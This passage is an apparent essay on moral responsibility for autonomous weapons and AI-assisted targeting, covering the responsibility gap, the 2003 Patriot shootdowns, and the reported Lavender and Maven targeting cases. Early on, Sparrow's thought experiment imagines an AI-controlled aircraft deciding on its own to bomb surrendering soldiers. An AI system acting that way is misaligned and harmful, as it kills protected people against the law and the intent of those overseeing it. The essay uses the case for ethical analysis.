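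Miller would also let courts hold a whole unit criminally liable for a very bad outcome because its members are jointly responsible for it. The unit could include people whose only fault was failing to prevent or report what others did. An obvious objection is that this punishes minor contributors for a catastrophe. Miller replies that punishment could vary with each person's contribution, and that commanders would usually deserve more.

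### The responsibility gap and the problem of many hands

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) makes the classic argument for a responsibility gap. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Neither its sensors nor its orders were at fault. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when the aircraft does it.

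Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine could be held responsible, and finds none of these options satisfactory. The more a machine acts on aims it has formed through experience, the less its actions can be attributed to the people who built it or sent it. But it is also hard to see how anyone could hold a machine responsible. Sparrow argues that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it. He considers this the least that people owe their enemies, and thinks the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why the deaths happened. He accepts that accidents will sometimes leave nobody responsible, but argues that using a weapon is unethical if it typically has this result.

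In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, Robillard (2017) sets out this argument and rejects it, holding that there are no killer robots to blame, only people. Wood (2024) similarly argues that one or more humans are almost always obviously responsible for deciding to deploy the weapon and for what follows. Miller adds that leaders who use a weapon they knew, or should have known, was unpredictable are morally responsible if it does unjust harm. These replies deal well with reckless commanders, but they give the relatives only half of what Sparrow thinks they deserve, because a commander can explain why the weapon was deployed but not why it killed men who were surrendering.

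Sparrow's argument is much weaker when applied to the radar-hunting munition. He says that weapons that merely find or pursue a target without immediate human control raise no ethical questions beyond those of other modern long-range weapons. The munition has no aims of its own, and the difficulty comes from the number of people involved, which is known as the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a harm, each contribution may be too small, too innocent or too poorly informed to justify blaming the person who made it. The problem is much older than autonomous weapons, and it arose in the strike on the hospital in Kunduz, where a human crew fired the guns.

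One response is to blame the organisation. Isaac Taylor, a philosopher at Stockholm University, proposed in *Who is Responsible for Killer Robots?* (2021) that an organisation as a whole may control an outcome and so be morally responsible for it. He thought this proposal was most promising for the organisations that design and develop the weapons. It draws on Christian List and Philip Pettit's theory of group agents, under which a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, has the understanding and evidence needed to judge the options, and controls which one it takes.

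The armed force in the radar case had a choice, control, and access to the evidence, which its staff could have fetched. It is much more doubtful that it had the understanding, since nobody had combined the error rate with the map. Groups can sometimes reach conclusions that no member has worked out alone, for example when a committee combines its members' votes under a formal rule. But this requires some process that produces the conclusion, and the armed force had none.

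A military organisation could be at fault even if it did not understand the risk. People are sometimes to blame for not knowing things they should have found out, and the same can be true of an organisation that keeps its test results where its planners never look. Critics of collective blame object that it falls on members who never shared the group's intentions or never knew what the group was doing. That is a good reason not to treat every clerk as guilty, but not an objection to requiring the organisation to pay compensation and change its procedures. Those measures would not settle whether some individual, perhaps whoever designed the procedures, also deserves blame.

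### Devitt: accepting responsibility in advance

S. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, wants a named commander to understand the weapon before it is deployed. In *Meaningful Human Command* she proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. She intends it for systems that are too fast, too slow or too numerous for people to supervise in real time.

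The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and people with operational experience. They would run the mission in simulation, slowing down fast events and speeding up slow ones so that a human could think about each decision. The directive would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it is suited to, the missions it may carry out, and the commander's aims and willingness to take risks. It would also distinguish the manufacturer's responsibility from the commander's. The commander who signs it must know the weapon intimately, while more senior officers need a summary of the main decision points and accept ultimate responsibility.

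For the radar-hunting munition, the directive might limit the search area and forbid launches in heavy rain. Whoever drafts it would have to consider the error rate and the map together, because they could not otherwise say what risk the commander was accepting. The proposal's main strength is that it puts knowledge spread across many people into a document that one person has to read, question and sign.

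Devitt considers whether a team should share the responsibility instead. She compares the weapon with a self-driving car, for which Australia has considered making the company liable while the software is driving, but rejects the comparison because acts of war are political. She thinks that tying such acts to particular people helps make the acts legitimate. Miller would probably reply that joint responsibility also ties acts of war to particular people, and to more people than individual responsibility does.

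Medical experience gives some grounds for scepticism. Devitt reports extensive evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness develops in ways patients and doctors did not foresee. War is at least as unpredictable. She replies that designers can restrict an autonomous system to functions for which planning is possible, and that the system will keep to its instructions, whereas a patient may change their mind. The second point also counts against her, because Amoroso and Tamburrini worry about a weapon that keeps to its instructions after the situation has changed.

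Patients also sign for a risk to themselves, whereas a commander signs for a weapon that may kill other people, and the technicians in the weather station have agreed to nothing. Devitt notes that commanders risk punishment and psychological injury if things go wrong. This gives them a reason to take the task seriously, but the danger they sign for is not their own in the way a patient's is.

The hardest question for Devitt's proposal is whether someone who signs without understanding can be morally responsible. Devitt argues that moral responsibility requires freedom to decide, knowledge of the circumstances and the ability to act. She compares this to a patient's directive, which is less valid if doctors withheld information. She concludes that a commander given only partial information to suit someone else's agenda could not be morally responsible. She also warns that soldiers may become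 a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a complex system in which they had little say.

Others would go further and let a senior officer accept responsibility in advance, as part of holding high office, for whatever the weapon does, foreseen or not. This has some appeal because the officer takes the job freely, knowing that the weapon may act in ways nobody expects, and the relatives of the dead would at least know whom to ask. But the officer would be risking other people's lives, and a promise to take the blame has little effect unless somebody enforces it. After a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, seven of them children, the Pentagon called it a tragic mistake and punished nobody.

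An officer who signs for a weapon without understanding it can still fairly owe the families of the dead an explanation, an apology and a resignation. Blame for the deaths, however, depends on what the officer knew or could have found out. An officer who signed the munition's directive without reading the section on weather would deserve blame. If the testers had left that section out, the officer would still have those obligations to the families, but the testers would deserve most of the blame.

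## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: operators who did not understand their system

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews shot down two friendly aircraft that their Patriot systems had misidentified as missiles. Three airmen died. The Army had seen the system make this kind of mistake in tests, but had not trained the crews to expect it.

Patriot is an air and missile defence system that has been in service since 1984. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its computer classifies them as aircraft or types of missile, and a small crew in a van watches the results on screens. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. It is an autonomous weapon in the UN's sense only in automatic mode, when it fires unless an operator stops it.

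### A Tornado classified as a missile

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a British board of inquiry, the aircraft had just begun its descent when it appeared on the radar of a Patriot battery. The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, and their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight at them. The system sent an electronic request for identification and received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

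Patriot recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of a reply to its identification signal. Its criteria were very broad because they drew on the many types of these missiles worldwide. A descending Tornado that did not identify itself met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit.

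The battery had problems of its own. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the fullest picture of the air traffic around them. Nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. (The board calls this "autonomous" operation, by which it means that the battery was on its own.)

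The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's board. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, mentions in passing that they had less than ten seconds. The board is the better source because it had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, although Hawley may have been counting from a later moment.

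The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The board considered this crew fully trained, but their training had focused on generic threats rather than on specific Iraqi threats and false alarms. A crew who knew that a descending aircraft with a failed transponder could look like an anti-radiation missile would have had a reason to wait longer within the minute they had. Waiting would still have been risky, because a real missile would have been about to hit them.

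The US and British inquiries emphasised different causes. US Central Command blamed the failure of the Tornado's transponder, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board accepted that the transponder had contributed, but most of the other factors it listed concerned Patriot: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation and the missing codes. It also criticised the people who had planned the aircraft's routes without considering where the batteries were. Neither inquiry found that the crew had broken a rule. The US investigators found no negligence, and nobody was disciplined or charged.

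### An order to get ready

Two days after the Tornado shootdown, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt.

Commanders had meanwhile decided they wanted a second look before Patriot fired. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

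On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to its battalion's command centre, which accepted the report. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front line, also detected an apparent missile and concluded that it was aimed at the battery. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that these reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. According to the article, the command centre then ordered the batteries to launch two missiles, and Lieutenant Nathan White died in his F/A-18.

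Hawley tells the last step differently. The tactical director, who was in charge at the command centre, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only that the batteries should prepare. But they were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know the batteries' mode or forgot it under pressure.

In this version of events, the commanders' safeguard worked only if the person using it understood what "ready" would do. He was one level above the battery consoles, where defenders of the organisational view would expect people to understand the system more fully.

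There was no incoming missile. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference, and thinks that the Patriot missile found nothing where the track had led it and locked on to the F/A-18 with its own seeker. *Machine Failing* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, adds that Patriot radars close to one another could produce "ghost tracks" of ballistic missiles when they followed the same aircraft. If this is what happened, the second battery did not independently confirm the first one's report, because the presence of two radars had helped to cause the false track. Their agreement then persuaded people that the track was real. The operators would have needed to know about ghost tracks to see that the second report was very weak evidence.

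Central Command's published summary did not explain how the operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile. White's father, an Air Force veteran, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

### What the Army and the manufacturer already knew

Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Hawley reports that software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and that information about it was not included in operators' training, tactics or standing procedures. The Tornado's crew died because Patriot mistook their aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. *Machine Failing*, citing Paul Scharre, reports that testers had found this risk and that the training left it out.

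The weakness of the friend-or-foe equipment was also known. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, noted that the encrypted system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Pilots knew that something was wrong and had come to fear Patriot's mistakes, even as its crews were learning to trust it. UPI (2003) reported that White had named American Patriots among his main worries in his last e-mail home.

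Some of the manufacturer's field staff seem to have been better informed than the soldiers. The Register (2004) prints an account of a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, who burst in on a crew and shouted "Don't shoot!" The anecdote doesn't show how often technicians intervened like this, but a battery without one present had nobody to give such a warning.

Hawley had given a more general warning in 1992, in a paper on the dangers of relying on Patriot's automatic mode. The mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a computer had little else to confuse them with. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft. When the Army first fielded it, the guidance was not to use the automatic mode. In the Gulf War of 1991, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little time for anything else, and the Army came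 out of the war confident in it. Hawley's paper did not persuade the people developing the system and its training. After the shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had "predicted everything".

Hawley has an obvious stake in a story about ignored warnings. He also concedes that his field can predict what kinds of error will occur much better than how many or when. But the British board and the Defense Science Board had no such stake, and both also criticised training that taught crews to trust the machine.

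Developers did not always know how soldiers used the system. In February 1991 a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 US soldiers after a Patriot battery failed to intercept it. *Machine Failing* attributes the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The crews, who knew how long it had been running, were unaware that this mattered.

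### Why a small error rate was dangerous

A misclassification rate low enough to look reassuring in a test report was not reassuring over Iraq, because coalition flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights in thirty days, against nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged, or more than 4,500 flights for every missile.

Suppose Patriot misidentified a friendly aircraft as a missile only once in every 4,500 flights. It would be right about friendly flights nearly 99.98% of the time, and a crew could reasonably call it excellent. But over the thirty days it would show about nine false missiles, as many as the real ones, so a missile on the screen would have about a one in two chance of being real.

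To see this, somebody has to combine the error rate with the amount of friendly traffic, just as somebody had to combine the munition's error rate with the map of weather radars. The testers had some idea of the error rate, and the air commanders knew the amount of friendly traffic. The crews had been told only that the system was reliable, which in one sense was true. By Hawley's count, US Patriot units fired eleven times in the campaign, and two of those times they hit friendly aircraft.

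### How much was the operators' fault

The Patriot crew deserves very little of the blame for the Tornado's loss. They read the screen, checked for a reply, and followed their training and rules. Blame is harder to assign for the F/A-18 because, by Hawley's account, the tactical director gave an order without understanding its effect. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for him, finding that he had enough evidence after the launch to abort the engagement. Hawley thinks this finding was hindsight. Central Command eventually decided that no discipline was warranted. An unofficial copy of NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* says that investigators also found violations of standard launch procedures, but the released summary gave no detail. If soldiers did break a rule that would have prevented the launch, they deserve more blame than Hawley allows.

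Even so, the organisation was responsible for most of the failure. Commanders chose to combine automatic mode with launchers on standby, so a routine order to ready the launchers had the effect of an order to fire. Hawley reports that the Army's personnel system put inexperienced people in key positions in the control vans and the command centre. The Army judged crews by how well they performed set drills, and its investigators wrote that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

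The most damaging point in Hawley's account is that Patriot's developers had assumed operators would make up for the system's known classification errors, but nobody had ever tested whether they could. The operators were therefore part of the weapon's safety case, yet the Army had not told them that catching these errors was their job.

Ding blames an earlier cause, the way the Pentagon buys software. Under the usual "waterfall" method, contractors work through requirements, design and development in order, and soldiers try the product only near the end, when changing it costs too much. Hawley recalls in *Machine Failing* that an insect landing on one early Patriot control panel could change its settings, and that the Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money. Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference in 2003, since they would have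 had very little time or information with which to overrule the computer.

The British board's findings suggest that this is too pessimistic about the Tornado. The board thought that a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft, and that a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise it as friendly. Ding is right that this crew, with what they had, could hardly have overruled the machine. But the Army could have put them in a better position by providing radios, codes and lessons, without redesigning Patriot.

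### Bode and Watts: a person at the console

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a 2021 study, that Patriot is not unusual among air defence systems. They catalogued the automated and autonomous features of these systems and examined cases in which they hit the wrong aircraft. The cases were the Patriot shootdowns and the downing of three airliners, Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020. They conclude that, as states have added automation over the decades, operators' control over particular decisions to fire has become nominal. An operator still sits at the console, but in their view often lacks the understanding that meaningful control requires and the chance to question the system's output.

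The Pentagon required "positive human control" over systems like Patriot but never clearly defined it. In his experience with Patriot, Hawley found that developers and users would say they had met this requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. In his view, a highly automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the official description.

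The evidence for the wider claim is weaker. Armed forces keep much about these systems secret, so a catalogue based on public sources can show which functions manufacturers have automated far better than how crews use them. Bode and Watts chose only disasters, so their incidents cannot show how often operators noticed an error and held fire, and such cases rarely make the news.

Not all of the disasters came from trusting a machine too much. *Machine Failing* reports that one officer in the information centre of the USS Vincennes, the warship that shot down the Iranian airliner, was uncomfortable with computers and used his screen to stick notes on. He needed to understand his equipment as much as the Patriot crews did, but he seems to have relied on it too little, while they trusted theirs too much.

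### Does knowing more reduce automation bias?

An inquiry can establish what operators did not know, but not whether better-informed operators would have held fire. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied the question experimentally in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from either a human or an AI. The people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most.

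This pattern closely resembles that of the Patriot crews, who knew enough to operate the system confidently but not enough to know when it was likely to be wrong. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short course could make operators more likely to accept a machine's mistakes than if they had never seen the machine.

But Horowitz and Kahn tested members of the public, who were not under attack. They measured general familiarity with AI, which is different from knowing that a particular radar misclassifies descending aircraft as missiles. They also compared people with different levels of existing knowledge about AI and did not train anyone. The most knowledgeable people may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as education or a habit of checking things. The experiment therefore gives a reason to worry about shallow training, but it does not show that deeper training would cure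 the bias.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from a case study of aviation that interface design contributes to automation bias even among users as highly trained as pilots. It recommends that designers keep to a consistent approach, particularly in systems they expect to upgrade. Patriot changed a great deal over 25 years. Hawley writes that as more functions became automatic, the operators' job shifted gradually from controlling the system to supervising it, and neither the training nor the Army's evaluation methods kept up.

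### Attempts to restore the operators' understanding

A critic of Bode and Watts could accept the whole record of 2003 and still argue that better training and displays could make the operator's control real, since the Army had hardly tried them. The Defense Science Board took this view and wanted operators to have more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. In its fuller, classified report, it asked for exercises on confusing situations, with surprises the crews had not been briefed on. US policy on autonomous weapons has since come to require adequate training and understandable interfaces.

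The quickest reform was to rely less on what the crews understood. After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its specific approval for any launch. Hawley observes that decisions about ballistic missiles are often too urgent for this, so the order in effect removed Patriot from the war. Luckily no more missiles came. The restrictions certainly prevented another wrongful launch, but they also meant the defence might not have worked when somebody needed it.

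The Army did come to accept that the system is not always right. It also added a further check on decisions to fire, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught operators how to query the computer's classification of a track.

The first indication of how well this was going came in 2006, when the Army tested new Patriot software meant to correct many of the faults of 2003. The test also included an enlarged command post that would give more people a view of the situation before anyone fired. Hawley reports that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The crews had completed their training sessions without reaching the expected standard, so the test was poor evidence of what well-trained crews could do. But it showed that three years after the deaths, and despite its own investigators' criticism, the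 Army had not produced such crews even for a trial. Its evaluators concluded that the new version demanded more of operators than the existing training standard prepared them for.

This had a bureaucratic cause. When a test exposes a fault in equipment, the programme's manager must submit a plan to correct it, and the evaluator follows its progress. The evaluator in 2006 judged that it had no power to require a similar plan from the commands responsible for training. It could tell them about a problem, but they did not have to answer. Hawley adds that the request to release the new software mostly passed over the problems with human performance. An organisation set up this way can learn a great deal about what its operators do not understand without anyone being obliged to train them better.

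By 2017 Hawley judged that the deficiencies had been only partly corrected. Training was not substantially longer, and soldiers moved to other posts before they had mastered the job. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He had also become less sure that training would be enough. Patriot's operators must watch for a rare error through long periods of inactivity, then work out within moments what the machine has done. The general who asked him to investigate the shootdowns had described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley now thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to ask people to supervise such a system reliably, and says he no longer knows what "adequately trained" would mean.

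He still accepts automatic air defence, because people could not keep up with a large salvo of ballistic missiles. He wants users to accept that the system is fallible, build trust in it gradually through experience, and train on hard cases. He also wants designers to revise their work as they learn how people use it. Ding similarly wants soldiers involved from the start, and points to software that the US Air Force used to schedule flights during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. Its developers had worked closely with its users, and repaired it within twelve hours when the number of flights overwhelmed it. This is encouraging, but a crew with a minute to decide cannot wait twelve hours for a repair.

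Hawley lists the flight decks of aircraft carriers among the organisations that manage dangerous technology well, because people there stay wary of small errors and accept the effort this takes. The ships around the carrier do not necessarily share this wariness. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s from the carrier Harry S. Truman, which it was escorting in the Red Sea. One missile hit a jet, and its two crew members ejected. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators found the cruiser's commanding officer had "low situational awareness" and that his team in the information centre could not help him regain it.

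## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran: what the approving officer could know

In two recent wars, software helped to produce targets faster than people could examine them. Israeli intelligence officers say their army used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza, and the United States used one called Maven in its air campaign against Iran. Both are decision-support systems rather than autonomous weapons, because people approve and carry out the attacks. Their use still tests, under favourable conditions, the claim that an organisation can hold the understanding its members lack, because the approving officer can look at a particular person or building before the strike, with analysts, lawyers and commanders available to help. If the important facts don't reach that officer, they are even less likely to reach someone who activates a weapon that finds its own targets.

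### How Lavender marked people

The public account of Lavender comes mainly from *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and its Israeli sister publication Local Call. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and were directly involved in using AI to choose people to kill.

By their account, Lavender processed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its developers had trained it on data about known militants, and it searched the population for people with similar characteristics. Four of the officers said it marked some 37,000 people, most of them as junior militants.

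The number of people Lavender marked depended on where the army set the threshold. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower ratings. At times the army also defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the system then proposed police officers and civil defence workers as targets. Another source, who had worked with the data scientists, said they had trained Lavender partly on data from employees of a Hamas-run ministry whom he did not consider militants. He thought this made the system more likely to mark civilians.

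About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand. They found that Lavender was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas 90% of the time, and the army then authorised its sweeping use. From then on, the officers said, the army expected them to treat a marking much like an order. They did not have to find out why the system had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence.

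One person in ten was not a member, and the 90% figure has two other limits. It measured affiliation, which one officer complained nobody had clearly defined, since it might include someone who helped Hamas without pay or who had left it years ago. It also described only one sample, and lowering the threshold would probably raise the proportion of errors because it brings in people against whom the evidence is weaker. An officer relying on the figure needed to know whether the army had changed the threshold since the check, just as a commander relying on the radar-hunting munition's error rate would need to know about the rain.

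### Twenty seconds for each person

B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target and handled dozens a day. The only identity check was whether the target was a man, because the army believed there were no women in the armed wings of the two groups, and listening to the target's voice was enough to confirm this. Someone also had to consider the expected civilian deaths, but B. said that he himself had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

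The check could catch cases where the system had marked a woman by mistake, but not the errors that B. described as most common, in which a militant had given his phone to his son, his brother or another man. It also could not catch cases where a man merely shared a militant's name and nickname.

Suppose an officer reviews 50 men in a day and the system is wrong about 10% of them. On average, five of the men are not militants, but the officer does not know which five. Refusing five men at random would help little, because the officer would still approve an average of 4.5 of the five mistakes. An officer who knows the error rate has reason to worry about the whole list, but still cannot tell which names to remove.

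Unlike the commander in the case of the four weather radars, who never received the testers' error rate, the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine knew that Lavender made mistakes and roughly how often. One said that the army treated mistakes statistically, so officers could go ahead without being sure about an individual. If these accounts are right, the organisation understood its tool reasonably well and had decided to accept the errors. But the approving officer lacked knowledge about the man being targeted. The raw intelligence might have supplied some of that knowledge, and an officer with a duty to do everything feasible to verify a target should at least have looked at it.

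One officer defended the practice by saying that in war nobody has time to investigate every junior militant. Reviewing 37,000 people takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each. At half an hour each, it takes 18,500 hours, or about 23 days for a hundred analysts working eight hours a day. Half an hour might not be enough, since the army's older procedure for targeting a senior commander involved cross-checking the evidence and finding out where he lived and when he was at home. But the calculation suggests that the shortage of time was partly a choice. B. said that superiors shouted at his unit to bring them more targets.

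He also made a better argument for Lavender, that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* summarises interviews in which Israeli veterans described to the newspaper Haaretz human work that was hardly more careful. One recalled that people with no intelligence background joined the army's targeting directorate, where staff marked anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook. Replacing the software with hurried and untrained people would not have given the approving officer much more basis for a decision.

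### What the Israeli military denies

Israel's military, the IDF, denies using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It says the software in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants whom forces may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. It says commanders assess the military advantage and the expected civilian harm for each target.

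Some of this is compatible with what the officers said, because an army can require an independent examination in its directives while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. But the two accounts contradict each other on whether software rated people. In addition to the accounts of its six sources, +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of the data science and AI centre at Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described a tool that ranked people by their similarity to known militants. He said that the unit set a threshold for attack, that the tool had helped to find Hamas missile commanders in 2021, and that people made the final decisions.

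The lecture makes the denial hard to accept as a general statement about the military's tools, but it doesn't establish how officers used such tools after October 2023. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. But RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

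### Officers who knew who was at home

Later testimony suggests that an officer could know a family was at home and still approve the bombing, whereas Lavender's critics usually complain that officers knew too little. The documentary *'NAZA'* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) is based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. One said that in hundreds of cases he knew a family was going about its ordinary life, with a television on or a baby crying, and then cleared the bombing of their home. Asked why, he replied, "You understand that the objective is to destroy."

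This officer had the most important facts in time to hold fire but did not, possibly because of the policy he worked under. Two of +972 Magazine's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, without weighing each case. Under such a rule, an officer needs to know about the family only to count them, because someone more senior has already decided, once for thousands of strikes, how many deaths are acceptable in each. Roff and Moyes wanted a separate judgement on each attack to prevent this. The IDF rejects the allegation and says that it does not make such assessments categorically.

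The film is not independent confirmation of the Lavender report. Yuval Abraham worked on both, and he and Rachel Szor say they had already published some of the testimonies in earlier investigations. *NAZA's allegation of a system*, published by Israel National News, objects that an estimate of civilian deaths does not by itself make a strike unlawful, because it leaves out the expected military advantage, and that the witnesses saw only parts of a much larger apparatus. Both objections are fair, but the second is not reassuring if some of these witnesses cleared the strikes, because they would have done so without seeing the rest of the apparatus.

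Abraham and Szor also say that in many cases the intended target was not in the house. +972 Magazine had earlier attributed such cases to officers not verifying the information in real time. The army reportedly used another program, called "Where's Daddy?", to alert officers when a marked person came home, but the person could leave again before the bomb fell.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead differ. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that two US Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

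Some facts do not depend on anonymous officials. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified missile fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess. The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, an elite branch of Iran's military. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base and that it had its own entrances, apparently by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

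In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an investigation led by a general from outside CENTCOM, the command that carried out the strike, and promised to share the truth, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. The investigator submitted a report in April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The Pentagon had still not released it on 26 November, O'Connor writes, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility as of late September.

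Almost everything else reported about what happened inside the military comes from anonymous sources, some of them directly involved in the investigation. They were in a position to know, but outsiders cannot check what they left out, and officials may prefer to blame software, budget cuts or another office.

By their account, CENTCOM drew up its target list for the first day with the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff with everything from choosing targets to directing operations. The school was entered into the system as a Revolutionary Guard facility and appeared among the recommended targets. It then went through a review that traditionally involves analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders.

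Many of the facts that could have saved the school already existed:

| Fact | Who had it | What went wrong, according to the reports |
|---|---|---|
| The site had new walls, entrances and play areas | Anyone who examined satellite images from 2018 or later | The targeting database still listed a military facility |
| The site had changed | An analyst, who recorded it in 2019 | The analyst's software had no link to the targeting database |
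| The building needed a new label | Staff who reviewed it several times after 2019 | Nobody updated the database |
| Maven was not responsible for finding faults in the intelligence | Palantir, by its own account | Some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information |

If the anonymous accounts are right, nobody passed the analyst's remark to the commanders, so they could not have ignored it, although press reports often mention "ignored warnings". As at Kunduz, people in the organisation had information that those carrying out the attack did not receive. The US military had only hours to correct the mistake at Kunduz, which may not have been enough, but here it had more than six years.

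The target was also a fixed building, for which a long planning process ought to work well. In Ekelhof's F-16 example, the pilot trusts staff who have studied a particular compound. Staff had done the same at Minab, but part of the compound had become a school and still carried its old label. Later reviewers who trusted the label added no knowledge about the target when they signed off. According to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), which relays the New York Times, CENTCOM produced the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

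### What staff expected Maven to check

In alleging over-reliance on AI, the officials said only that some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to detect outdated information, and that it was unclear why the staff had expected this. They did not accuse Maven of mistaking a school for a naval base, since the label was wrong before anyone entered it.

The Los Angeles Times reports that Palantir denies responsibility for the data that goes into Maven and for spotting weaknesses in the intelligence, and that the company says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir can be right about the software even if the officials are right too, because the program may have worked as intended while staff relied on it for a check it did not perform.

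To avoid this, staff needed to know only whether Maven would warn them when a target's file was out of date. They did not need to read its code. Some of the operators relied on the system to catch their errors, whereas Patriot's developers had relied on operators to catch the system's. This differs slightly from the automation bias that Horowitz and Kahn measured, because the CENTCOM staff seem to have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that something had checked for problems.

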